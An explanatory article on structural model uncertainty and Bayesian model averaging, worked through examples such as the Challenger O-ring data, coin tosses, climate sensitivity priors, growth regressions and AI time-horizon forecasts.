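# Structural model uncertainty: Bayesian model averaging, multi-model ensembles and expert-weighted models

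## What it means for a model's structure to be uncertain

Structural model uncertainty is doubt about the form of a model, including which variables belong in it, which equations connect them, and which steps lead from cause to effect. Every numerical estimate of a risk comes from a model, and analysts usually report their uncertainty about the numbers inside it while treating its form as settled. If the form is wrong, the reported margin of error may be far too narrow. The common remedy is to run several differently built models on the same question and combine their results, giving each model a weight. Statisticians do this through Bayesian model averaging, climate scientists through multi-model ensembles, and earthquake engineers through logic trees, which are diagrams whose branches are alternative models weighted by experts. Estimates of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI)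 depend just as heavily on the form of a model, and there is much less data to check it against.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how uncertainty about a model's structure arises. The night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold would weaken the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The forecast was 31 °F, and none of the 23 earlier flights on record had been colder than 53 °F. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, fitted several regression models to that record to estimate the probability that the primary O-ring in a joint erodes at a given temperature. One model uses a single linear term for temperature, and another adds the square of temperature. The two curves are nearly identical over the temperatures at which the shuttle had flown. At 31 °F, however, the first puts the probability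 of erosion at 0.90 on average and the second at 0.54, with a very wide spread. The record could not show which model was right, because their predictions differ noticeably only at temperatures at which the shuttle had never flown.

Measurements of AI progress have raised the same difficulty. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) compares METR's exponential trend with a model that multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for basic capability and one for reasoning. The projections stay close until about July 2026, after which the exponential keeps accelerating and the other model levels off. Ge and colleagues grant that data alone cannot rule out either. *(Updated) METR's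 data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports four reasonable models that fit the record equally well but give very different forecasts. METR's plot ended in May 2026 with the system Claude Mythos, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) still describes the growth on it as exponential. That counts against a single S-curve that Ge and colleagues also fitted, which put the fastest growth in June 2025. It is little evidence for or against the two-curve model, because that model's projection had not yet separated from the exponential when the plot ended.

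### Structure, parameters and chance

Draper writes a model as a pair, M = (S, θ), where S is the set of structural assumptions and θ is the set of parameters, whose meaning depends on S. In the simplest O-ring model, S includes the assumption that the log-odds of erosion change in a straight line with temperature, and θ holds the height and slope of that line. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the slope, given that there is a line. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a line is the right shape, whether the equation should include the pressure that engineers used in leak tests, or whether temperature matters at all (some of those involved in the launch decision thought it did not). The risk analyst Granger Morgan makes the same distinction, between uncertainty about coefficient values and uncertainty about a model's functional form.

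An error bar on a parameter doesn't measure uncertainty about the model's structure. METR's original method, for example, assumes that the log-odds of an AI system completing a task fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human working time rises. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An increase in a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much easier step than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. A confidence interval for the slope of the straight line doesn't account for the flat stretch, because every slope in the interval still gives a straight line.

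Even an engineer who knew for certain that the probability of erosion at 31 °F was 0.90 could not say whether a particular joint would erode on a particular morning. The remaining uncertainty is aleatory variability, which is randomness in the process itself that more knowledge would not remove under the model in use. Doubt about the figure 0.90 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which evidence could reduce. Parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty are both epistemic. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical data, so their knowledge of that randomness is imperfect.

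Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends on the model in use. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. If someone learned to measure the condition of each O-ring before launch, some of the uncertainty previously treated as aleatory would become epistemic. The boundary is therefore partly a choice. Analysts at PNNL, a United States national laboratory, describe this ambiguity as well recognised in conventional probabilistic risk assessment, and mention the view that it is unimportant so long as it does not affect the findings relevant to the decision.

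### Combining the predictions

Take K models and give each a weight, w₁ to w_K, with the weights summing to one. If model k assigns probability p_k(y) to an outcome y, the combined prediction is the mixture

p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + w_K p_K(y).

For a quantity such as a price or a temperature, the mixture is a whole distribution. If model k predicts a mean μ_k with variance σ_k², the mean of the mixture is the weighted average μ = Σ w_k μ_k, and its variance is

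Σ w_k σ_k² + Σ w_k (μ_k − μ)².

The left-hand sum is the within-model variance, the average of each model's predictive variance. The right-hand sum is the between-model variance, which measures how far apart the models' central predictions are. An analyst who selects one model sets the between-model variance to zero.

Suppose two equally weighted models predict 2 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined mean is 3. The within-model variance is 0.5², or 0.25, and the between-model variance is 1, since each prediction lies one unit from the mean. The total variance is 1.25, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.12, compared with 0.5 for either model alone. More precise estimates within the models would not help much. If both standard deviations fell to 0.1, the combined standard deviation would still be slightly above 1. The combined mean can also mislead. If both predictive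 distributions are normal, the mixture has peaks near 2 and 4, and a value near 3 is only about a quarter as likely as a value near either peak.

Averaging the predictions of different models increases uncertainty, whereas averaging repeated measurements reduces it. Two independent, unbiased measurements of the same quantity, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, have an average with a standard deviation of about 0.35. But Draper points out that a composite forecast is less uncertain than its ingredients only if all of them are assumed unbiased, which plainly fails when models differ in structure. For example, two models that predict 2 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, cannot both be right.

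In the Challenger analysis, Draper combined six models and found a variance of 0.0473 for the erosion probability at 31 °F, of which 0.0338 was within models and 0.0135 between them. The straight-line model alone gave 0.0227, less than half the combined variance. From the paper's figures, more than half of the between-model variance comes from the model with the squared temperature term, which has only 6% of the weight. Another quarter comes from the model with no temperature effect, which has 0.5%. An unlikely model can thus contribute much of the between-model variance if its prediction is far enough from the rest. Combining the models hardly changed the average erosion probability, which was 0.88, and it strengthened the case against launching.

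Even after averaging, the true value may fall outside the range that anyone considered plausible. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University ran ten econometric models of the world oil price under twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Under the reference scenario, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, with a standard deviation of $8 between models. The actual price was about $13. Draper recalculated the forecast with weight on all twelve scenarios and an allowance for the error of each individual prediction, which raised the standard deviation to about $30. Differences between scenarios accounted for about 40% of the variance, differences between models within a scenario for another 40%, and prediction error for the rest. Anyone planning on the wider distribution would have hedged far more. Even so, the actual price fell just below the distribution's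 lowest percentile, about $14, and Draper had to choose the allowance for prediction error himself, with the outcome already known.

For an event that either happens or does not, the mixture formula reduces to a weighted average of probabilities. Put 70% of the weight on a model that gives a 1% risk and 30% on a model that gives 20%:

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 0.7% + 6.0% = 6.7%.

The second model has only 30% of the weight but contributes nine-tenths of the total risk. If further study cut the first model's risk from 1% to zero, the total would fall only to 6.0%. If it cut the second model's weight from 30% to 10%, the total would fall to 2.9%. When one model predicts a much higher risk than the others, the combined estimate therefore depends mostly on that model and its weight. The combined estimate also doesn't show whether the models disagree. Two models that both gave 6.7% would produce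 the same total. The difference wouldn't matter for a single bet, but it would be worth finding out which model is better only if they disagreed.

### Whether the true model is on the list

The formula works for any list of models and any weights. What the weights mean depends on how the list stands to the truth, for which statisticians use three terms. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, take them from earlier work by Bernardo and Smith:

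- **M-closed:** the true model, meaning the process that actually generated the data, is one of the candidates, though nobody knows which.
- **M-complete:** the true model is not among the candidates. The analyst has a fuller model that represents what he or she believes, but works with simpler ones because they are easier to compute or to explain.
- **M-open:** the true model is not among the candidates and the analyst cannot write it down, for want of time, expertise or computing power.

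In the M-closed case, a model's weight can be the probability that the model is true. In the M-complete and M-open cases, every candidate is false, so the weight can't literally be that probability and has to represent something else, such as how much the model improves a combined prediction.

Draper shows that analysts cannot reach the M-closed case by listing every possible model, even for a very small problem. Ten yes-or-no observations can come out in 1,024 different sequences, and a fully general model needs a probability for each, which takes 1,023 free parameters. The standard assumption of ten independent trials with one fixed chance of success takes one. Ten observations are too few to identify a model in a space that large, and each further observation roughly doubles the number of parameters in the general model. Analysts must therefore give most conceivable models a weight of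 zero, and a model that starts at zero stays there whatever the data. Draper advises looking for alternatives that are plausible given the evidence and would also change the prediction substantially, since a model that agrees with those already on the list adds little.

### Where the methods and the weights come from

The statistical methods grew out of a complaint that analysts search the data for a well-fitting model and then calculate their margins of error as if they had never searched. Draper cites a simulation by Adams, who generated data in which the outcome had no relation to any of the predictors and then applied 114 strategies for building a regression. The average p-value, which is small when a fit looks too good to be chance, should have been 0.5. Every strategy that used either of two standard procedures for selecting variables produced an average below 0.01. According to Steel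 (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, the economist Edward Leamer had already described Bayesian model averaging in 1978. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1987), in *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, proposed a programme for carrying doubts about models through to final decisions, and Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, presented the method in a tutorial with software. Other fields came to the problem separately. Weather and climate researchers had to reconcile several simulations of the same atmosphere, and analysts of nuclear plants had to estimate the chance of earthquakes larger than any in the local record.

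Uncertainty about a model's structure can affect the sign of an answer as well as its precision. Steel reports work by Durlauf and colleagues on whether capital punishment deters murder. As they varied the assumptions about what drives homicide, the estimate ranged from 63.6 lives lost per execution to 20.9 lives saved. A researcher could have supported either side by publishing only one of those models.

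The weights can come from four sources. Analysts can calculate them from the probability that each model gave to the observed data, as with the Challenger weights, which started from equal shares and were updated using the 23 flights. They can also use predictive scores, holding back some observations and looking for the mix of models that forecasts them best. Draper describes a related procedure for time series, in which the analyst forecasts from various past dates as if each were the present, then adjusts the weights until the stated uncertainty matches the errors. Where there is no suitable record, experts can assign weights by judgement. Draper did so for the oil scenarios, giving the reference case 0.32 and the other scenarios less weight the more unusual conditions they required. Finally, every model can get the same share, as each of the ten econometric models did. Equal shares still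 depend on how somebody drew up the list. If one of two rival models appears in three slightly different versions, its share rises from a half to three-quarters.

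## Bayesian model averaging, step by step

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by how probable it made the data that analysts have already observed. The analyst starts by listing K candidate models, M₁ to M_K, and gives each a prior probability, p(M_k), of being the true one. Each model also needs a prior distribution over its parameters, p(θ_k | M_k), which describes how plausible the different parameter values are before the data come in. The analyst then works out the probability that each model assigned to the data D, averaged over that prior:

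p(D | M_k) = ∫ p(D | θ_k, M_k) p(θ_k | M_k) dθ_k.

This average is the model's marginal likelihood. It is high only if the parameter values that the prior favoured also predicted the data well. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior probability of each model, which serves as its weight:

p(M_k | D) = p(D | M_k) p(M_k) / [p(D | M₁) p(M₁) + … + p(D | M_K) p(M_K)].

The last step is to put these weights into the mixture formula for combining predictions of a new outcome y:

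p(y | D) = p(M₁ | D) p(y | D, M₁) + … + p(M_K | D) p(y | D, M_K).

Here p(y | D, M_k) is model k's prediction after the analyst has updated its parameters on the same data. With only two models, it is often easier to work in odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods.

### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. In the first model, the coin is fair, so the chance of heads is exactly 0.5 and there are no free parameters. In the second, the chance of heads is unknown and has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Each model starts with a probability of 0.5.

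If the coin is fair, all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses are equally likely, and 120 of them contain exactly 7 heads. The marginal likelihood is therefore 120/1,024, or 0.117. Under the unknown-bias model, the flat prior makes all eleven possible counts of heads, from 0 to 10, equally likely, so the marginal likelihood is 1/11, or 0.091. The prior probabilities are equal and cancel out, which leaves the fair-coin model with a weight of

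0.117 / (0.117 + 0.091) = 0.56,

and the unknown-bias model with 0.44. For the next toss, the fair-coin model gives heads a probability of 0.5. The unknown-bias model, updated on the ten tosses, gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.67. The averaged prediction is 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.67, which is about 0.57.

Seven heads in 10 counts in favour of the fair coin because the marginal likelihood of the unknown-bias model averages over every bias that the prior allowed, and many of those biases make 7 heads unlikely. Chances of heads below 0.4, for example, make up 40% of the prior, and none of them gives 7 heads a probability above about 4%. The unknown-bias model can still fit the result better if the chance of heads is set to 0.7, which gives 7 heads a probability of 0.267, more than twice the fair-coin figure. But a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible results, which leaves less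 for the one that occurs. The fair-coin model puts 66% of its probability on 4, 5 or 6 heads, and the unknown-bias model only 27%.

This penalty for flexibility arises without a separate rule against complicated models, and strong enough data can outweigh it. If the same coin went on to land heads 70 times in 100, the weight on the fair-coin model would fall to about 0.2%. The size of the penalty depends on the prior for the parameters, and Steel warns that model weights are typically quite sensitive to that prior.

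For many models the integral has no exact solution. A common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rests on the approximation

log p(D | M_k) ≈ log L_k − (d_k / 2) log n,

where L_k is the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values, d_k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. In other words, the analyst takes the best fit and divides it by √n for each parameter. In the coin example that gives 0.267/√10, or 0.084, against the exact 0.091, and the weight on the unknown-bias model comes out at 0.42 instead of 0.44. The approximation is cruder when a model has many parameters and few observations.

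### When the list is too long to work through

In regression, the uncertainty is usually about which predictors to include. Each predictor can be in or out, so k predictors give 2^k possible models. Thirteen predictors give 8,192 models, which a computer can work through in seconds. Steel describes a data set on economic growth in 72 countries from 1960 to 1992 with 41 candidate predictors, which give about 2.2 trillion models. Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997) wrote in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models* that averaging over every combination is often impractical. Analysts commonly either discard most of the models or sample from them.

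A rule called Occam's window determines which models to discard. The analyst drops any model whose posterior probability is far below that of the best one, commonly less than a twentieth of it. A stricter version also drops a model if removing some of its predictors would give a more probable one. The analyst then rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. Wang's lecture notes, *第十一章 贝叶斯模型平均* ("Chapter 11: Bayesian model averaging"), give an example with crime rates in 47 US states and 15 predictors. Of the 32,768 possible models, 51 remained under the looser rule and 14 under the stricter one. Discarding thousands of models can remove a large share of the total probability, even if each has a negligible weight. When Hoeting and colleagues regressed body fat on 13 measurements such as weight and wrist size, the ten best models had 57% of the posterior probability, and the other 8,182 together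 had 43%.

The alternative is a random search, known as Markov chain Monte Carlo model composition. The computer starts at one model and repeatedly proposes another, typically by adding or removing one predictor. The search always moves to the proposed model if it is more probable than the current one, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the proposed model's posterior probability divided by the current model's. Over a long run, the share of steps spent at each model approaches its posterior probability. The ratio involves only two models, so there is no need to sum the denominator over trillions of them. In a comment published with the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, the statistician Merlise Clyde noted that large problems with correlated predictors remained difficult.

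When the models are combinations of predictors, equal prior probabilities carry an assumption about model size. They give each predictor a 50% chance of inclusion, so with 13 predictors the analyst expects six or seven to matter. In Wang's reanalysis of the body-fat data, the posterior average was 3.4 predictors. An analyst can set a separate prior chance for each predictor instead. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) describes another way to use expert knowledge. A specialist supplies imaginary data, the analyst updates equal priors on them, and the result becomes the prior for the real analysis.

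Analysts usually summarize the thousands of model weights by reporting a posterior inclusion probability for each predictor, which is the total weight of the models that contain it. Hoeting and colleagues calculated these probabilities for a Mayo Clinic trial of a drug for primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. The trial enrolled 312 patients, and the models predicted survival from the treatment and 14 other variables. The best single model had a weight of only 17%. Age and two blood measurements had inclusion probabilities of almost 100%, a liver enzyme had 22%, and the drug had 2%. When a conventional significance test finds no effect, it can't show whether the effect is absent or the data are too weak to detect it. Here, Sroka and colleagues interpreted the 2% as evidence that the drug had no effect and the 22% as indecisive.

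Economists have used the method to settle a dispute about why some countries are richer than others. Steel recounts that two influential studies found the quality of institutions to be the only robust cause of development, while a third found that trade dominated. Each considered only a few models, built around a favoured theory. Two later studies used Bayesian model averaging on a wider set and found that institutions, trade and geography all mattered. The three theories are compatible, and if a regression leaves out two of them, their effects can show up in the estimate for the third. Averaging could correct this only because the analysts had included models that combined the theories.

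### Whether it makes sense to average coefficients

Analysts often also average a predictor's coefficient across all the models and report the result as the predictor's overall effect. Banner and Higgs (2017), in *Considerations for assessing model averaging of regression coefficients*, object that this average may have no useful meaning. A regression coefficient measures the difference in the outcome associated with a predictor while the other variables in the model stay fixed, so its meaning depends on which other variables the model includes.

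In the body-fat data, for example, heavier men generally have more body fat, so a model with weight as its only predictor gives weight a positive coefficient. R-bloggers' *Replicating the Body Fat Example from "Bayesian Model Averaging"* shows that the most probable model contains weight, abdomen size and wrist size, and that its coefficient for weight is negative. The sign changes because this model compares men with the same waist and wrist sizes, among whom the heavier ones tend to carry more of their weight as muscle and bone. An average of the two coefficients would describe neither this comparison nor the one across all men.

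Predictions don't have this problem, because a predicted body-fat percentage for a particular man means the same thing in every model, whatever variables went into it. Banner and Higgs point out that in ordinary linear regression, averaging the coefficients is a legitimate shortcut to the averaged prediction. Multiplying the averaged coefficients by the man's measurements gives the same answer as averaging the predictions directly, but it is a mistake to interpret the averaged coefficients as effects.

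Steel's formula applies only to quantities that have a common interpretation across models, yet he also counts estimating the effects of predictors among the method's main uses. These positions are compatible when every model is meant to estimate the same causal effect, such as the number of lives saved or lost as a result of an execution, and the models differ in which other influences they adjust for. Their estimates are then of one quantity, so an average is meaningful. But a software-generated list of all possible combinations of predictors usually isn't designed to answer one causal question. When it isn't, a predictor's effect has no common interpretation across the models, and the formula doesn't apply to it.

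### Tests on data held back from the fitting

Hoeting and colleagues tested the method by fitting models to part of a data set and predicting the rest. For body fat, they fitted the models to 142 men and tested them on the other 109. They compared the average over all the models with single models chosen by three standard selection procedures. For each man in the test group, each method produced an interval that should have had a 90% chance of containing his true body-fat percentage. According to Wang, the averaged intervals contained it 90.8% of the time, and those from the single models less than 85%. Other splits of the data gave broadly the same result. The single models' intervals were too narrow because they left out the between-model variance.

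In another comment published with the tutorial, Draper replied that the researchers had left out an obvious alternative, a single regression with all 13 predictors and no selection. He fitted it, and its intervals covered 86.4% of the test group, with a standard error of 3.3 points. That is better than the selected models and worse than averaging, but averaging covered about five more men out of 109. Draper then simulated a data set ten times as large with the same statistical properties. The regression with all the predictors covered 89.2% of new cases from it, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Much of the benefit of averaging in this example therefore came from having few observations for the number of predictors.

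Averaging had a smaller advantage in the liver-disease trial. Hoeting and colleagues split the patients at random so that 61 deaths fell in each half, fitted the models to one half, and scored them on the probability they assigned to the deaths in the other. On this logarithmic score, where lower is better, averaging scored 217.1, a standard stepwise selection procedure 220.7, and the single most probable model 221.6. The 3.6-point difference between averaging and the stepwise model means that averaging assigned about 6% more probability per death, since exp(3.6/61) is 1.06. The researchers also sorted the test patients into risk groups, and 81% of those whom averaging placed in the high-risk group died, compared with 75% for the stepwise model and 72% for the most probable model. Draper called the result "hardly a rousing victory" and calculated standard errors of 5 or 6 points for these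 percentages.

Together, the tests are good evidence that intervals from a single selected model can be too narrow, and weaker evidence that averaging improves predictions enough to matter in practice. They also come from problems with a few hundred cases of the same kind as the ones the analysts wanted to predict.

### What the weights are for

In theory, model averaging performs better than these tests found, but only under particular conditions. According to Steel, the averaged point prediction has the smallest expected squared error, and the averaged probabilities have the best expected logarithmic score. Both expectations are over the analyst's own priors, so the guarantees apply to the average over a long series of hypothetical problems. In each problem, a model is drawn according to the prior model probabilities, parameter values are drawn from that model's prior, and the data are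 then generated from that model with those values.

For the coin, this would mean choosing between the two models at random, drawing a bias from the flat prior if the unknown-bias model comes up, and tossing ten times. Among the repetitions that produce 7 heads, the next toss lands heads 57% of the time, which matches the averaged prediction. No other forecast based on the same ten tosses can have a better logarithmic score on average, though another forecast may well do better in a single case. For example, if this coin is fair, an analyst who used only the fair-coin model would have predicted the next toss more accurately. The guarantee does not hold if the true model is not on the list, or if the priors poorly describe the problems the analyst meets.

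The calculation assumes that exactly one model generated all the data, so the weights express uncertainty about which one it was. They are not chosen to produce the mixture that predicts best. Minka (2002) made this distinction in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, after Pedro Domingos had compared several ways of combining models on benchmark data and found that Bayesian model averaging did worst. Minka called the method "soft model selection". The weights are spread across models only while there are too few data to identify a single one, and they concentrate on one model as the data accumulate.

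His example uses three overlapping circles on a plane. The true label of a point is "o" if it lies inside at least two of the circles and "x" otherwise. Each of the three models uses a different circle and labels a point "o" if it lies inside. An equal vote among the three is always right. Bayesian model averaging instead moves its weight towards the circle that fits the labels slightly better than the others, so its predictions get worse as it receives more data.

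Minka adds that this happens however small the difference between the models is. If one has an error rate of 20% and another 19.99%, the second eventually gets all the weight. Over 50,000 cases, those rates amount to 10,000 errors and 9,995. If both models assume a one-in-five chance that any label is wrong, a correct prediction is four times as probable as an error, so five fewer errors multiply the second model's odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. The second model would then have more than 99.9% of the weight, even though the two are almost equally accurate and combining them might be better than using either alone.

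Bayesian methods can still find a good combination if the analyst changes the list of candidates. Minka suggests making each candidate a weighted blend of the original models and putting a prior over the blends. The posterior then represents uncertainty about which blend is best, and in the example with the circles it converges on the equal vote.

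## When the evidence cannot tell the models apart

Bayesian model averaging can shift weight towards the better models only if the models assigned different probabilities to the data. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, so a Bayes factor of one leaves the prior weights unchanged, whether they came from experts, a convention or an equal split over a list that may include the same model twice. The averaged figure does not show whether the data changed the weights. Bayes factors close to one are common for rare disasters, because few records are long enough to distinguish one low probability from another.

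### Thirty years without an event

Suppose the annual risk of a disaster is 0.1% under one model and 1% under another, and thirty years pass without one. The probability of that record is 0.999³⁰, or 0.970, under the lower-risk model and 0.99³⁰, or 0.740, under the higher-risk model. The Bayes factor is 0.970/0.740, or about 1.31 in favour of the lower-risk model. It is close to 1 because thirty years without a disaster are likely under both models.

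Three analysts who start with different weights on the safer model end up as follows:

| Prior weight on the safer model | Weight after thirty years | Combined annual risk before | Combined annual risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 0.91% | 0.89% |
| 50% | 57% | 0.55% | 0.49% |
| 90% | 92% | 0.19% | 0.17% |

The highest estimate was about five times the lowest at the start, and still is after thirty years of shared evidence. Each quiet year multiplies the odds on the safer model by only 0.999/0.99, or 1.009, so a Bayes factor of 20 would take about 330 quiet years. Even then, the analyst who started with 10% on the safer model would reach only 69%. A single disaster would multiply the odds on the riskier model by ten, and cancelling that effect would take about 250 quiet years.

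### How the width of a prior changes a model's weight

The two disaster models have no free parameters. When a model does have them, the analyst's prior for those parameters also affects the model's weight, even if it has almost no effect on the fit. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. Normal priors centred on zero with scales of 10, 100 and 1,000 are all nearly flat over that range, so they give almost the same estimate. But a wider prior puts more of its probability on values that fit badly, which lowers the marginal likelihood. Increasing the scale from 10 to 100 or 1,000 therefore divides the model's posterior odds by roughly 10 or 100. If the model had a 50% probability against a single rival, it would fall to about 9% or 1%.

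This leads to the Lindley–Bartlett paradox, named after the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Maurice Bartlett, who both wrote about it in 1957. Suppose an experiment estimates an effect at 3 units, with a standard error of 1. A conventional test would reject the hypothesis of no effect, because chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero only 0.3% of the time. A Bayesian comparison might set a model in which the effect is exactly zero against one in which it is unknown and has a normal prior centred on zero. If the prior's standard deviation is 10, the Bayes factor is about 8.6 in favour of an effect. At 100 it is 0.9, so the models are nearly level. At 1,000 it is 0.09, which favours the model with no effect by about eleven to one. Under the model with an effect, the estimate stays between 2.97 and 3 for all three priors.

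An analyst who chooses a very wide prior to assume as little as possible may almost rule out the model that contains it. In the limit of infinite width, the model gets no weight, whatever the experiment found. This problem did not arise in the earlier coin example because the chance of heads has to lie between 0 and 1, which limits how wide its prior can be. Many parameters have no such limits.

Steel notes that the sensitivity of model weights to priors does not disappear as the sample grows. With a hundred times as much data, widening the prior from 10 to 100 would still divide the model's odds by ten. That can reverse the order of models that are close, though it makes little difference to the final weights if the evidence for one model is strong enough.

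### Climate sensitivity under different priors

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. It is a parameter, but each possible value works like a separate model, and the prior gives each value its starting weight. *Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) estimated sensitivity using a simple model of the Earth's energy balance with two unknowns, the sensitivity and the rate at which heat mixes into the ocean. The data were the part of 20th-century warming due to greenhouse gases and the amount of heat the climate system absorbed per degree of warming. With a uniform prior on sensitivity, the upper end of the 5–95% range was 11.6 °C. In a 2014 correction, Frame and colleagues raised it to 14.5 °C after finding errors in how they had used the data.

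Much of that upper limit comes from the prior. A uniform prior makes a sensitivity between 10 and 20 °C ten times as probable as one between 2.5 and 3.5 °C before the data are considered, because the interval is ten times as wide. An analyst could equally well put the uniform prior on the climate feedback parameter, which measures how much more heat the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to this parameter, so a uniform prior on feedback implies a prior on sensitivity that is inversely proportional to the square of sensitivity. The range from 10 to 20 °C then starts with less than half the probability of the range from 2.5 to 3.5 °C. Strong data would override either prior, but the IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, described the observational constraints on high sensitivities as still weak, so the priors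 influenced the results.

The choice of prior can change the estimate greatly even when the measurements are identical. Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory estimated climate sensitivity from data on the Earth's radiation budget, with assumptions equivalent to an almost uniform prior on feedback. According to Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, their 95% upper limit was about 3.5 °C and their median about 1.5 °C. The IPCC restated the result with a uniform prior on sensitivity, which raised the limit to 14.2 °C and the median to 2.4 °C. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves reanalysed the same data with two other priors, one of them based on expert opinion. In the abstract of their 2011 paper, reproduced in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), they call the properties of the uniform prior unacceptable. Under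 assumptions they consider reasonable, they put the 95% limit close to 4 °C, and certainly well below 6 °C.

Lewis is a persistent critic of high sensitivity estimates, and he also objects to the priors that Annan and Hargreaves used. But those in the dispute agree that the prior matters. In their correction, Frame and colleagues stand by their main conclusion that prior assumptions help explain the marked differences in published upper limits.

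### Growth regressions and revised data

Weights can be unreliable even when the Bayes factors are far from one. Ciccone and Jarociński (2010), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, applied Bayesian model averaging to 67 possible causes of economic growth between 1960 and 1996. They repeated the analysis with three successive versions of the Penn World Table, a standard source of national income estimates. The revisions were modest. Growth rates in versions 6.1 and 6.2, for example, had a correlation of 93.5%. The posterior inclusion probabilities of several variables nevertheless changed completely:

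| Variable | Version 6.0 | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative price of investment goods | 77% | 98% | 2% |
| Share of land in the tropics | 57% | 70% | 5% |
| Population density in 1960 | 9% | 74% | 2% |
| Fertility in the 1960s | 3% | 12% | 91% |

Ten variables had an inclusion probability above 50% in version 6.1 or 6.2. Eight of them were above 50% in only one version, and their probabilities each differed by more than 40 percentage points between the two.

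This happens because the method converts small differences in fit into large differences in weight. With 88 countries, a model's marginal likelihood in this analysis is proportional to its sum of squared errors raised to the power of −44. If a revision reduces that sum by 1.5% in every model containing a particular variable, the variable's probability almost doubles relative to the others. Ciccone and Jarociński show the effect in models with one variable each. The best variable explained 33% of the variation in growth and had a probability of 84%, while the sixth-best explained 25% and had a probability of about 0.6%.

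Ciccone and Jarociński also made 30 artificial data sets by adding small random errors to the growth rates in version 6.1, keeping the correlation with the original at about 98%. Close to half of the 67 variables met the usual criterion for a robust cause of growth in some of these data sets and failed it in others. They concluded that income data are too inaccurate for an analyst with no prior view to learn which variables matter. Here the formula treats errors in the income figures as evidence about growth because the models don't allow for such errors.

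Feldkircher and Zeugner (2011), in *Replicating The Impact of Data Revisions on the Robustness of Growth Determinants*, replied that much of the instability came from the particular set-up. The versions covered different numbers of countries, and one of the standard priors for the coefficients was extremely wide. With 67 candidate variables, that prior divides a model's marginal likelihood by about 67 for each extra variable, before accounting for any improvement in fit. They compared it with a flexible prior, whose width depends partly on the data. For each variable, they divided the highest inclusion probability across the three versions by the lowest. The average ratio was 43 with the wide prior, 19 with the same prior and a common set of 79 countries, and about 5 with those countries and the flexible prior. These figures are rough because they come from a short demonstration run. They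 suggest that the width of the prior caused a good part of the instability, though a fivefold difference between versions of the same data is still large.

### Reporting a range of answers

An analyst who cannot defend a single prior can repeat the calculation with several and report the range of results. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. In the disaster example, raising the prior weight on the safer model from 10% to 90% lowers the annual risk from 0.89% to 0.17%. This range is more informative than 0.49% alone because it shows how little the thirty-year record has narrowed the estimate.

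The range depends on which priors the analyst includes. Weights from 1% to 99% would widen it to between 0.11% and 0.99%, nearly the figures of the two models. If the analyst allows every possible weight, the range is 0.1% to 1% both before and after the thirty years, so the evidence has no effect on it. Priors for parameters are even harder to bound, because there is no widest prior, and the analyst can push a model's weight as close to zero as they like by widening the prior on its parameters further.

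A narrow range of results across priors can also give false reassurance, because it covers only the priors that somebody thought to try. Ciccone and Jarociński tried two approaches to the coefficients and a further prior for the number of variables, and found the same instability each time. Feldkircher and Zeugner then greatly reduced the instability with a prior that Ciccone and Jarociński had not tried.

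### Finding the prior at which a decision changes

An analyst can sometimes avoid choosing a prior by working backwards from a decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $3 million a year and would entirely prevent the disaster, which would cost $600 million. The measure is worth buying if the annual risk is above 0.5%. After the thirty quiet years, the combined risk is 0.5% for an analyst who began with 49% on the safer model, so only those who began with less should buy the measure. The decision is close for an analyst who began near 50%.

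If the disaster would cost $2 billion, the threshold falls to 0.15%, and the decision changes only at a prior weight of about 93%. All three analysts in the table should then buy the measure, although their risk estimates differ by a factor of five. If the threshold were below 0.1% or above 1%, both models would lead to the same decision, and their weights would not affect it.

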